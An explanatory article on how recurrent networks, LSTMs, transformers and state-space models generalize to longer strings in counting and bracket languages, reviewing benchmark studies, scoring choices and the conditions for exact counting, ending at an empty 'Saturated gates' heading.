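# Length generalization of counting and bracket matching in neural networks across the Chomsky hierarchy

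## What are counting and bracket languages, and why test networks on longer strings?

A neural network shows length generalization when it correctly handles strings longer than any in its training data. Researchers often study this with counting and bracket languages, which are artificial languages with short, exact rules, such as having as many b's as a's or matching every opening bracket with a closing bracket of the right type. Because the rules are exact, an experimenter can generate strings of any length and know the right answer for each, which is seldom possible with English. The theory of computation also specifies what kind of memory is needed to recognize each of these languages, so a network's successes and failures on longer strings are evidence about the kind of memory it has learned to use.

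### Languages and the machines that recognize them

A formal language is a finite or infinite set of strings over a finite alphabet. For example, the language Parity contains all strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. A machine recognizes a language if it accepts every string in the language and rejects every other string.

The simplest recognizer is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and reads the string one symbol at a time. Its next state depends only on the current state and the current symbol, and it accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. Parity needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Each 1 switches the state and each 0 leaves it unchanged. The languages that finite automata recognize are called the regular languages.

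The language a^n b^n consists of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. No finite automaton recognizes it, because the automaton would need to be in a different state for every possible n after reading the a's, and n has no upper limit.

A counter machine gets past this by adding one or more integer counters to a finite automaton. At each step it can raise or lower a counter by one, but it can read a counter only by testing whether it is zero. Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg (1968) gave the classic account in *Counter Machines and Counter Languages* and singled out machines that work in real time, taking one step per input symbol. The languages that these machines recognize are called real-time counter languages.

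Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, describe a machine with one counter and three states that recognizes a^n b^n. It starts in an "a" state and adds one to the counter for each a. At the first b it moves to a "b" state, and it subtracts one for each b. Any a that comes after a b moves it permanently to a rejecting state. It accepts if it finishes in the "b" state with the counter at zero. On aabb the counter goes 1, 2, 1, 0 and the machine accepts. On aaba the last a sends the machine to the rejecting state, whatever the counter holds.

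Recognizing the language a^n b^n c^n (abc, aabbcc and so on) takes two counters. Each a raises the first counter, each b lowers it and raises the second, and each c lowers the second. Both must end at zero. The same method works for m different letters, each repeated n times in a fixed order, with m − 1 counters.

A pushdown automaton instead has a stack, a pile of symbols that it can read, add to and remove from only at the top. This lets it recognize palindromes with a marked middle, such as abxba. The automaton pushes each symbol onto the stack until it reaches the x, then pops one symbol for each new one that arrives and checks that the two match. This works because symbols come off the stack in reverse order, and the second half of a palindrome is the first half reversed.

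The linguist Noam Chomsky arranged language classes in a hierarchy in 1956. In its modern form each class contains all the classes listed above it:

| Class | Machine | Memory beyond the states | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite automaton | None | Parity |
| Context-free | Pushdown automaton | A stack | a^n b^n |
| Context-sensitive | Linear bounded automaton | A tape no longer than a fixed multiple of the input | a^n b^n c^n |
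| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | An unlimited tape | Descriptions of Turing machines that halt |

### Bracket languages

Dyck-1 is the set of correctly nested strings over one type of bracket. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) defines membership by two conditions on running counts. The closing brackets may never outnumber the opening ones at any point, and the two totals must be equal at the end. One counter can check both. It goes up at each opening bracket and down at each closing one, and the machine rejects if a closing bracket arrives while the counter is at zero. On (())() it runs like this:

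| Symbol read | ( | ( | ) | ) | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter afterwards | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The string `(()())` is balanced. The string `())(()` also has three brackets of each kind, but it is not balanced because its third symbol is a closing bracket that appears when no bracket is open.

Dyck-1 requires a more flexible counter than a^n b^n, because the count can change direction any number of times instead of rising once and falling once. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) call this ability dynamic counting in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*. They used Dyck-1 to test for it because earlier work on LSTMs had covered only counters with one or two turns.

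Dyck-k extends the idea to k types of bracket. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) uses a grammar in which a well-nested string is either empty or consists of an opening bracket, a well-nested string, a closing bracket of the same type and another well-nested string. For example, ([]) is in Dyck-2.

The string ([)] is not, and it shows why counting stops being enough. Give a machine one counter for round brackets and one for square brackets, and compare it with a stack:

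| Symbol read | ( | [ | ) | ] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round counter | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Square counter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stack, bottom to top | ( | ( [ | mismatch: the top is [ | |

A machine with one counter per bracket type accepts the string `([)]`, because neither counter goes below zero and both end at zero. A stack machine rejects it at the third symbol, because the closing bracket is round and the most recent open bracket is square. The counters record how many brackets of each type are open, but not the order in which they opened.

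In Shuffle-Dyck, each bracket type must balance separately, regardless of how the types are nested. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, give ([)] as a member of Shuffle-2, the version with two bracket types. Every Dyck-2 string is also in Shuffle-2, but the reverse is false. Even within a string that belongs to both, the two languages can allow different next brackets. After ([, Dyck-2 allows only the square closing bracket, while Shuffle-2 allows either. A network that has only learned to count each bracket type separately will therefore get some Dyck-2 strings right but still predict wrong continuations along the way.

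Bounded-depth Dyck puts a fixed limit m on the number of brackets that may be open at once. This makes the language regular, since a finite automaton can use one state for each possible list of open brackets. With two bracket types and a depth limit of three, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 such lists. The limit also has a linguistic motive, since Hewitt and colleagues note that clauses in human language rarely nest more than three deep. A regular language can still need many states. Thirty bracket types and a depth limit of five give about 25 million lists, far too many for a network to learn one by one. The network has to store the list itself in a compact form, and Hewitt and colleagues prove that a recurrent network can do this with a number of hidden units proportional to m log k, where k is the number of bracket types.

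### Where counter languages sit in the hierarchy

Counter machines have no row in the Chomsky table because they do not match any of its levels. The language a^n b^n is context-free and a^n b^n c^n is context-sensitive, a level higher, but counters are enough to recognize both. Marked palindromes are context-free, but no real-time counter machine can recognize them. According to Bhattamishra and colleagues, the counter languages include every regular language and fall within the context-sensitive languages, while the counter and context-free languages overlap without either class containing the other.

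Weiss and colleagues prove that a machine with a fixed number of states and counters cannot recognize palindromes of every length. Each counter changes by at most one per step or resets to zero, so after n symbols it has at most 2n + 1 possible values. A machine with q states and k counters can then be in at most q(2n + 1)^k distinct configurations. With ten states and two counters, that is at most 16,810 configurations after a first half of twenty symbols, but there are 1,048,576 strings of twenty a's and b's. Two different first halves must therefore leave the machine in the same configuration. If each is followed by an x and the reverse of one of them, only one of the resulting strings is a palindrome, but the machine gives the same answer for both. Adding states or counters only increases the length at which this happens, because 2^n eventually exceeds any polynomial in n.

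The same argument rules out Dyck-2 if the a's and b's are replaced with round and square opening brackets, because each sequence of opening brackets has exactly one correct sequence of closing brackets. In *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020) use this kind of reasoning to measure a neural network's memory by how the number of reachable configurations grows with input length. The number stays constant for a finite automaton and grows polynomially for a counter machine. It must grow exponentially for a memory to distinguish every input sequence from every other.

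The restriction to real time matters because a machine with two counters can compute anything a Turing machine can if it has unlimited time. But Fischer and colleagues proved that a machine with k counters that reads its input once needs on the order of 2^(n/2k) steps to recognize odd-length palindromes of length n. The recurrent networks in these experiments do a fixed amount of work per symbol, so the real-time machine is the fair comparison.

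Which counter operations are permitted also matters, though less. In the simplified machine that Weiss and colleagues define, the change to a counter depends only on the current symbol and is never larger than one. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (Merrill, 2020) shows that this machine cannot recognize a^m b^(2m), which has twice as many b's as a's. The general machine can, by adding two for each a and subtracting one for each b.

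Merrill also proves that no real-time counter machine can work out whether a Boolean expression in prefix notation is true, although a single counter can check that it is well formed. For each symbol, the counter adds the number of arguments the symbol takes, minus one. A network can thus pass a test of well-formedness while representing almost none of the structure that gives the expression its meaning.

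### The networks

An Elman network is the simplest recurrent network. It keeps a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, and updates it after every symbol by the rule h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b). Here x_t encodes the current symbol, h_{t−1} is the previous hidden state, and training sets the weights W, U and b. The tanh function maps each entry of the sum to a value between −1 and 1.

A gated recurrent unit, or GRU, adds gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. One gate, z_t, blends the old state with a new candidate u_t: h_t = z_t h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) u_t. Since this is a weighted average, the state stays between −1 and 1.

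A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, carries a second vector called the memory cell. Its update is c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t g_t, where g_t is a candidate value between −1 and 1. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old cell to keep, and the input gate i_t sets how much of the candidate to add. The two gates are independent, so both can be close to 1 at once. The cell then adds the candidate to its old value, and the update rule does not limit the sum. A third gate controls how much of the cell the rest of the network receives.

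A transformer uses attention instead of carrying a running state from symbol to symbol. At each position, attention compares that position's vector with the vectors at other positions, or only at earlier ones if the model is predicting the next symbol. It turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one and takes the weighted average. A small feed-forward network processes the result, and the model repeats the procedure over several layers. Averaging by itself ignores order, so designers usually add positional encodings, numbers that mark each symbol's position in the string.

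A stack-augmented network is a recurrent network with an external stack attached. *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets* (Joulin and Mikolov, 2015) describes the general idea as giving a recurrent network a structured memory that can grow. At each step the network performs a blend of push, pop and no action. The blend changes smoothly with the network's weights, so ordinary gradient-based training works. Tape versions replace the stack with a row of cells, and the network can move along the row in both directions.

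The choice among these designs matters in practice, even though Siegelmann and Sontag proved in the 1990s that a plain recurrent network can simulate a Turing machine. Their construction needs infinitely precise numbers because it packs an entire stack into the digits of one value. Weiss and colleagues estimate that in 32-bit arithmetic it would run out of precision after about 15 pushes. Strictly speaking, any network with d hidden units of p bits each is a very large finite automaton, because it has at most 2^(dp) configurations. Saying that an LSTM behaves like a counter machine therefore describes how it organizes its memory over the lengths that anyone will test.

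### Why longer strings

Many different rules fit any finite training set. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which has infinitely many possible continuations. For a^n b^n, if n never exceeds 50 in training, a finite automaton with about a hundred states can classify every string in that range correctly by giving each count its own state. New test strings in the same range can't distinguish this automaton from a true counter, so the test needs a longer string, such as 51 a's followed by 51 b's.

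Trained networks can be accurate on strings of the lengths they were trained on and less accurate on longer ones. Suzgun and colleagues trained GRUs on Dyck-1 strings of up to 50 symbols. The median network got 100% of new strings in that range right, but only 84% of strings between 52 and 100 symbols. A conventional test set, drawn from the same lengths as the training data, would not have revealed this drop.

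Many experiments test on much longer strings. Delétang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) also trains on strings of up to 40 symbols, but tests on strings of up to 2,560.

Testing on longer strings usually changes more than length. Longer random Dyck-1 strings also tend to nest more deeply, so a counter must reach values that never came up in training. The 2026 experiment avoids this by using bounded-depth Dyck with thirty bracket types and at most five open brackets, which makes the strings longer but no deeper. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) also tests generalization to more bracket pairs separately from generalization along a structural measure such as depth. If a network fails on long strings of familiar depth,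 the cause cannot be a count outside the range it saw in training.

Success far beyond the training range is strong evidence that a network has learned the rule, since a lookup table would be unlikely to keep giving right answers at ten times the length it was built for. Failure is harder to interpret. Delétang and colleagues point out that small numerical inaccuracies can add up over a long string even when the network's procedure is right. For example, a network that adds slightly too little at each "a" will eventually miscount. A single accuracy figure at length 500 does not distinguish this fault from having no counter at all.

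### Extracting a machine from a network

One way to separate them is to extract a machine from the trained network, which means building an automaton or grammar that describes what the network computes and can be analyzed exactly. Tests alone cannot replace this step if the claim covers every length. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that without extracting the automata, they cannot strictly claim that their networks generalize to inputs of arbitrary length.

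Their analysis of a recurrent network on Parity is a small example of extraction. They plotted the network's hidden states in two dimensions and found four clusters, one for each combination of the running result and the last symbol. Treating each cluster as a state and recording which cluster follows which on reading a 0 or a 1 gives a four-state automaton. Two states would have been enough, but the four-state version is also correct for strings of any length. This conclusion applies to the network only if its hidden states stay inside the clusters however long the string becomes.

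Extracting a machine from a network that counts is harder because the network's hidden values spread out as the count grows instead of settling into a fixed set of clusters. The extracted machine therefore needs its own counter or stack. Its fidelity is its agreement with the network, not with the intended language. Suppose a network handles a^n b^n correctly up to n = 200 but accepts strings with one b too many for larger n. The textbook one-counter machine recognizes the language perfectly, but a machine that reproduces the network's error has higher fidelity, even though it gets the language wrong on the same strings as the network.

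## Which networks pass at which level of the hierarchy, and how is passing measured?

Delétang and colleagues compared five kinds of network on tasks from three levels of the Chomsky hierarchy. Plain recurrent networks passed the regular tasks. Recurrent networks with a stack also passed most of the context-free tasks, and those with a tape also passed some context-sensitive tasks. LSTMs and transformers did not fit any one level. Both could sort a long string, which is a context-sensitive task, but the LSTM failed every context-free task and the transformer failed three of the four regular tasks.

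These pass-or-fail results depend on the experimenters' choice to use one test format, a score that allows occasional errors, and the best of many training runs. Other experimenters made different choices and got different results, sometimes on the same task.

### Test formats

A network outputs numbers, so an experimenter has to decide which numbers count as a correct answer. In the format closest to the theory, the network reads a whole string and outputs one number between 0 and 1, and a value of at least one half counts as acceptance. The machines in the Chomsky hierarchy also accept or reject strings, so the theory applies directly. However, training needs strings outside the language as well as inside it, and Delétang and colleagues point out that no general method produces a finite set of outside strings that is sure to be sufficient. The network also gets only one bit of feedback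 per string, after the last symbol.

Predicting the permitted next symbols avoids both problems. The network reads only correct strings, and after each symbol it lists every symbol that could come next. In Dyck-1, the right list after `(()` is both brackets, and after `(())` it is an opening bracket or the end of the string. A network that always gets the list right can recognize the language by rejecting any string that contains a symbol not on the list predicted just before it. However, this format makes learning easier, because the lists used in training reveal continuations that never appear in the training strings.

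In a harder version, the network is given only the symbol that actually came next, not a list of the allowed ones, and outputs a probability for each candidate, as language models do. Delétang and colleagues object that the right probabilities can depend on the string's length, which the network isn't given. For example, if a palindrome starts with "a", the second letter must also be "a" if the palindrome has two letters, but can be anything if it has three.

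Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained networks to map an input string to an output string. In their Reverse String task, the network reads aabba and then five blank symbols, and it outputs one letter of abbaa at each blank. Every input has exactly one correct output, so training needs no negative examples. A task's level is that of the simplest machine that can compute the mapping. Reverse String counts as context-free because reversing a string requires a stack, even though its inputs and outputs are arbitrary strings of a's and b's, which form a regular language. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, object that such results concern a hierarchy of functions, which theorists understand less well than the hierarchy of languages.

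Even within the mapping format, a small change can reverse a result. Delétang and colleagues also tried feeding each output symbol back in as the next input, which for the transformer meant restricting attention to earlier positions. The transformer's best score rose from 52.8% to 100% on Duplicate String (output the input twice) but fell from 91.9% to 40.4% on Bucket Sort (sort the input's digits). The scores of the plain recurrent network and the LSTM moved by only a few points.

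### Five networks on fifteen tasks

Delétang and colleagues trained a plain recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, a transformer, and two RNNs with an added memory, the Stack-RNN and the Tape-RNN. They trained each network for a million steps on freshly generated strings of 1 to 40 symbols, then tested it on strings of 41 to 500 symbols. The score is the percentage of correct output symbols, averaged over the test lengths. They reported the best run over ten random seeds and several other settings, and counted 90% as a pass. Guessing gives 50% on tasks with two possible symbols and 20% on tasks with five.

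The study reports training 20,910 models, but about 6,300 of them were for the comparison of the five architectures. Most of the others were for side experiments, such as 6,750 runs to test whether larger transformers and longer training help.

The fifteen tasks comprise four regular, four context-free and seven context-sensitive ones. These seven show the pattern and its exceptions:

| Task | Level | RNN | LSTM | Transformer | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN |
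|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity Check: is the number of b's even? | Regular | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse String | Context-free | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Modular Arithmetic: evaluate a bracketed expression modulo 5 | Context-free | 41.3 | 59.2 | 32.5 | 96.1 | 95.4 |
| Solve Equation: find the unknown in such an expression | Context-free | 51.0 | 67.8 | 25.7 | 56.2 | 64.4 |
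| Duplicate String | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 |
| Binary Multiplication | Context-sensitive | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| Bucket Sort | Context-sensitive | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

The tasks themselves plausibly explain some of the exceptions. In Solve Equation, the result comes only at the end of the input, so a machine has to evaluate the expression for all five possible values of the unknown at once. Binary Multiplication takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the input length, but these networks do a fixed amount of work per symbol. Bucket Sort is context-sensitive, but five counters are enough for it, one per digit, which explains why an LSTM can pass it and still fail to reverse a string.

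The Tape-RNN also had help well suited to some tasks. It could jump along the tape by exactly the length of the input, as duplicating a string requires, and in some runs it had extra steps between reading the input and answering.

No task in this battery tests membership in a^n b^n or in a Dyck language. The battery tests counting through Bucket Sort, and counting modulo small numbers through the regular tasks. Brackets appear in Modular Arithmetic and Solve Equation, where the network has to store a partial result at each opening bracket and retrieve it at the matching closing one. This takes a stack even though there is only one type of bracket, so a low score on these two tasks does not show that a network cannot recognize Dyck-1.

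Training string length also affected whether a network passed. The Stack-RNN failed on Reverse String when its training strings were shorter than ten symbols, probably because there were few enough to memorize. More computation generally did not help the transformer. With up to 25 layers and ten million training steps, its score on Parity Check never rose above 52%. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* suggests that the hierarchy sets a hard limit on what scaling can achieve, but confines this claim to its own setup. It also acknowledges that when a network fails, suitable weights might exist that training did not find.

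### Best runs, average runs and error margins

Delétang and colleagues reported the best run because they wanted to know whether an architecture can learn the right procedure at all. Someone who trains a single network would care more about the average. Applying the same 90% mark to the averages over seeds changes the totals, most of all for the Tape-RNN:

| Network | Tasks passed, best run | Tasks passed, average | Runs per task |
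|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 4 | 4 | 30 |
| LSTM | 5 | 4 | 30 |
| Transformer | 2 | 0 | 150 |
| Stack-RNN | 7 | 6 | 30 |
| Tape-RNN | 11 | 6 | 180 |

Judged by average score, the Tape-RNN passes no more tasks than the Stack-RNN. Its average on Binary Addition is 74.3%, although its best run reaches 100%. The LSTM's pass on Bucket Sort also depends on its best run, since its average is 79.4%. The number of attempts, shown in the last column, also matters because a network with 180 attempts has more chances of a lucky run than one with 30.

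Scoring individual symbols is also more lenient than scoring whole strings. If a network gets each symbol right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets 37% of 100-symbol strings entirely right, and fewer than 1% of 500-symbol strings. The LSTM's 99.3% on Bucket Sort means about two wrong symbols in an output of average length. A sorted string consists of up to five runs of equal digits, and placing two of the boundaries one position off would make two symbols wrong. The score therefore does not show that the LSTM counts exactly.

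In *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023) measured how much failure a small error margin can hide. A network scores higher on their index if it learns from less data and generalizes further. To score b, it must train on 1,000/b strings and then pass a test on the 1,000 × b strings that follow the longest training string in order of length. For a^n b^n, a score of 10 means the network trained on 100 strings, with n no higher than 20, and then passed for every n up to 10,020.

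They tested an LSTM, an LSTM with a stack, a network with a tape-like memory called the Baby-NTM, and a small network that an evolutionary search had selected for minimum description length (MDL). In each cell below, the first number allows a 0.5% margin and the second allows none:

| Language | LSTM | Stack-LSTM | Baby-NTM | MDL network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 10, <1 | 10, <1 | 10, 1 | 10, 10 |
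| a^n b^n c^n | <1, <1 | 2, <1 | 10, <1 | <1, <1 |
| a^n b^m c^(n+m) | <1, <1 | 10, <1 | 4, <1 | 4, 4 |
| Dyck-1 | <1, <1 | <1, <1 | <1, <1 | 2, 2 |
| Dyck-2 | <1, <1 | <1, <1 | <1, <1 | <1, <1 |

On a^n b^n, a network that has not learned to count can score within half a percentage point of perfect. Accuracy is measured only at the steps where the next symbol is certain, which are the b's after the first one and the end of the string. A network that always predicts b gets only the end wrong, so it scores at least 99.5% from n = 200 onwards. The end is the only step that tests the count, and its share of the score shrinks as the string grows.

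The MDL network kept its score under the strict rule, and on a^n b^n it was still correct at n = 35,000, the largest n tested. It did not reach a score of 1 on a^n b^n c^n or Dyck-2. The suspected reason is that the evolutionary search failed to find better networks.

A zero margin can also be too strict. Under it, a network passes on the Dyck languages only if it gives every forbidden symbol a probability of exactly zero, but most networks produce probabilities with the softmax function, which does not output exact zeros. This does not explain the LSTM's failure on Dyck-1, since it also failed there with a nonzero margin.

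The differences in scoring make older results hard to compare. Lan and colleagues list a 2001 LSTM that passed its test on a^n b^n up to n = 1,000 after training up to n = 30, and a 2018 LSTM that began to accept incorrect strings at n = 256 after training up to n = 100. The 2001 study tested only correct strings and checked the predicted symbols against a threshold. The 2018 study trained a classifier and tested it on both correct and incorrect strings.

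### Networks trained to accept or reject

Butoi and colleagues trained RNNs, LSTMs and transformers directly as recognizers of 18 languages, of which seven are regular, four context-free and seven context-sensitive. Many are versions of the earlier tasks. For example, Bucket Sort becomes a language of strings such as 41#14, where the digits after the # must be the digits before it in sorted order. They also included Majority and Dyck-(2,3). Majority consists of the binary strings with more 1s than 0s, and recognizing it takes only a counter. Dyck-(2,3) has two types of bracket and a depth limit of three.

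For positive examples, they picked a random length and generated a string of that length. For regular languages, they walked through a finite automaton, giving equal weight to every move available in a state and correcting the probabilities so that the walk ended at the chosen length. Half of their candidate negative examples were random strings. For the other half, they took a correct string and made random insertions, deletions or replacements, usually one or two.

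The test would be too easy if all the negative examples were random strings. For a^n b^n, only about one in 50,000 random 20-letter strings of a's and b's has all its a's before its b's, so a network that checked only the order of the letters would reject nearly every random negative without counting. An edited string such as aaabb has its letters in the right order but unequal counts.

A network can score well without doing the main computation, even when the test includes edited strings. Marked Reversal is the language of palindromes with a marked middle, such as 001#100. A recognizer that checks only whether there is exactly one marker accepts all the positive examples, which make up half the test, and rejects nearly all the random negatives. If every edited string receives at least one edit, about 57% of them still have exactly one marker, and the recognizer wrongly accepts those. By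 this rough calculation, it would score about 86%. The best transformer in the study scored 87%, so its score is not evidence that it did more than check the marker, although it may have.

Butoi and colleagues found such a shortfall in Cycle Navigation, where a string lists moves around a five-position circle and ends with the final position. All three architectures reached only 93%, and the worst errors were on strings with the right format but the wrong final digit. All three would have passed with a 90% pass mark.

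The networks had five layers and about 64,000 parameters. They were trained on a fixed set of 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on every length from 0 to 500. For the average scores below, the best version of each network was chosen using other strings of up to 40 symbols. For the best scores, it was chosen using strings of up to 80. The longer strings gave some guidance about longer inputs, so the best scores test whether the architecture could reach a solution at all.

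| Language | Transformer average, best | RNN average, best | LSTM average, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 56, 60 | 71, 100 | 90, 100 |
| Even Pairs (same first and last symbol) | 99, 100 | 60, 100 | 83, 100 |
| Dyck-(2,3) | 70, 82 | 95, 100 | 91, 98 |
| Majority | 97, 100 | 90, 95 | 95, 100 |
| Marked Reversal | 64, 87 | 70, 95 | 74, 95 |
| Bucket Sort | 63, 88 | 84, 96 | 69, 83 |

By the paper's stricter standard, networks got perfect scores only on regular languages and Majority, though the transformer's score on Majority was 99.6% before rounding. The averages are slightly inflated because each comes from whichever of four training objectives had the highest average on the test set.

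The results agree with Delétang and colleagues that transformers struggle with Parity, but differ on Even Pairs. In the earlier study, the RNN and LSTM solved Even Pairs with every seed, while the transformer averaged 67.7%. Here the transformer did best on average. Training is a more likely explanation than the test format, which is unlikely to matter because the answer to Even Pairs is yes or no in both studies. Delétang and colleagues generated fresh strings throughout training, while the RNN here had 10,000 fixed ones. With accept-or-reject feedback alone, the RNN's best test score on Even Pairs was 52%. When it was also trained to list the permitted next symbols, its best run reached 100%. Across all the languages, though, this extra training helped in some cases and hurt in others.

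The reversal on Bucket Sort is more relevant to counting. The LSTM's best score had been 99.3% and the RNN's 27.9%, but as recognizers the LSTM scored 83% and the RNN 96%. Butoi and colleagues call the LSTM's result surprising, since its memory cell can act as a set of counters. They suggest that several layers, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and a different activation function may have helped the RNN. The experiments do not separate these causes, so neither result alone establishes how well the two architectures count.

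### State-space models

State-space models, such as Mamba, are newer recurrent networks with a simpler update. Each entry of the state follows the rule h_t = A(x_t) h_{t−1} + B(x_t), where the current symbol x_t determines both the multiplier A and the increment B. Because the update is linear in the old state, a computer can process all positions of a training string in parallel, which it cannot do for an LSTM.

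Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, prove that a state space model can represent a counter by setting A to 1 and B to plus or minus 1. They also prove that Mamba and similar models, in which the multiplier A is never negative, can recognize a regular language at every length at finite precision only if the language is star-free. Roughly, this means that recognizing the language does not require counting modulo some number. Parity requires counting modulo 2, so these models cannot recognize it at every length, even though it belongs to the lowest level of the Chomsky hierarchy.

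The authors then trained Mamba on 27 languages from the test suite of Bhattamishra and colleagues. The networks were trained on strings of up to 50 symbols to predict which symbols could come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right. LSTMs were perfect on all 27 languages. The table gives the percentage of strings correct in each length range, starting with the transformer scores from the earlier study. The Mamba scores are for the number of layers that did best on strings of 51 to 100 symbols.

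| Language | Transformer: 1–50, 51–100, 101–150 | Mamba: 1–50, 51–100, 101–150 |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 62.6, 13.9 |
| Shuffle-Dyck, two types | 100, 100, 93.0 | 100, 65.5, 9.7 |
| a^n b^n | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 21.3, 0 |
| a^n b^n c^n | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 7.6, 0 |

Mamba's accuracy fell sharply on strings slightly longer than those in training for every one of these languages, even though the theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist. On strings of up to 100 symbols, it scored 100% on ten of the eleven star-free languages and 99.9% on the other. Sarrof and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the size of the stored values, which can stay bounded for star-free languages but grow without limit for counters.

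The transformer looks much stronger here than in the other two studies, but this test contains only correct strings and stops at 150 symbols instead of 500. The results show that a transformer can track a count well enough to predict legal continuations at three times the training length, though not how it would respond to a string with one bracket too many.

Performance on ordinary text predicts these scores poorly. *xLSTM* (2024), which introduces an extended version of the LSTM, compares models by perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). On pages from the music magazine NME's website, Mamba scored 13.28, the transformer Llama 14.12, and two versions of xLSTM 13.43 and 13.12. Mamba predicted those pages better than Llama, yet on strings longer than 50 symbols, transformers beat Mamba on every counter language in the suite.

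### Length and depth

In random balanced bracket strings, maximum depth grows much more slowly than length. If all balanced strings of n pairs are equally likely, the average maximum depth is close to √(πn) − 3/2, so going from 50 brackets to 1,000 raises it only from about 7 to about 38. In a^n b^n, the same change in length raises the highest count from 25 to 500. A network can therefore pass on long random Dyck-1 strings with a counter that works only over a small range.

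Mamba did much worse on a^n b^n than on Dyck-1. This may be partly because every a^n b^n string longer than 50 symbols takes the count higher than it went in training, while many Dyck-1 strings of the same length do not.

A test set may also contain only strings slightly longer than those in training. Lan and colleagues order their test strings by length, which works well for a^n b^n because it has one string per length, but Dyck-1 has 58,786 strings of eleven pairs. If the longest training string had ten pairs, the next 10,000 strings would all have eleven. The Dyck-1 failures in their benchmark therefore occur on strings barely longer than those in training, and the MDL network's score of 2 is weak evidence of how it handles long strings.

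Sarrof and colleagues also tested Mamba on strings that were longer but no deeper than those it was trained on. They trained it on bounded-depth Dyck with eight bracket types, a depth limit of ten and strings of up to 700 symbols. With two layers, it was close to perfect on strings of 700 to 1,400 symbols. By contrast, doubling the length in Dyck-1 cut the share of correct strings by more than a third. The training strings were also far longer in the bounded-depth experiment, so depth is not the only difference between the two.

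The 27-language suite allows a closer comparison because it tests Dyck-1 and D12 with the same training lengths and scoring rule. D12 is Dyck-1 with a depth limit of twelve, written with a's and b's instead of brackets. On strings of 51 to 100 symbols, a three-layer Mamba got 99.9% of D12 strings and 54% of Dyck-1 strings right. The transformer got 1.5% of D12 strings and 100% of Dyck-1 strings right.

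The depth limit thus reverses the ranking of the two architectures. Mamba no longer has to store ever larger values, but the transformer has to make an extra distinction. In Dyck-1 the permitted next symbols depend only on whether any bracket is open, while in D12 they also depend on whether exactly twelve are open, because no opening bracket can come next at that depth.

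## How can a recurrent network count exactly?

An exact counter must go up and down by equal steps and keep its value unchanged between steps. An LSTM can meet both conditions within the limits of its number format. A GRU or an Elman network with tanh can count only within a limited range, because its stored values are bounded. The conditions are easiest to derive for a network with a single unit.

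### The smallest counter

*Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2023) analyses a recurrent network that stores one number, h, and has no activation function. An opening bracket changes h to Uh + a and a closing bracket changes it to Uh + b, where U is the recurrent weight and a and b are the amounts added for each bracket. h starts at zero, and the network accepts a string if h is exactly zero at the end.

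The target language contains every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, in any order, so it includes `)(`, which is not in Dyck-1. A single linear unit cannot recognize Dyck-1 because it would also have to record whether the count ever fell below zero.

El-Naggar and colleagues prove that the network accepts exactly this language if and only if U = 1 and b = −a, with a not zero. Six short strings are enough to force these values:

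- `(` and `)` are unbalanced, so neither a nor b is zero.
- `()` is balanced, so Ua + b = 0. This means that b = −Ua and that U is not zero.
- `((` is unbalanced, so Ua + a is not zero and U is not −1.
- `(())` is balanced, so U³a + U²a + Ub + b = 0.
- `()()` is balanced, so U³a + U²b + Ua + b = 0.

Subtracting the last equation from the one before it and dividing by U gives (U − 1)(a − b) = 0, so either U = 1 or a = b. If a = b, then b = −Ua gives U = −1, which the string `((` has ruled out. So U = 1, and therefore b = −a. Conversely, if U = 1 and b = −a, then h equals (n − m)a after n opening and m closing brackets, which is zero only when n = m.

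All the balanced strings in the proof are correctly nested. Training on Dyck-1 strings alone would therefore not loosen the conditions.

A small departure from the two conditions causes a larger error in deeply nested strings than in side-by-side pairs. Take U = 0.99, a = 1 and b = −1. After ten side-by-side pairs (`()()()...`), h is about −0.09. After ten opening brackets followed by ten closing ones, it is about −0.91, almost a whole count off. h can never exceed 100, because at that value the 1% loss at each step cancels the 1 that the step adds. El-Naggar and colleagues found that trained networks come close to the two conditions but generally do not meet them.

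### Saturated gates

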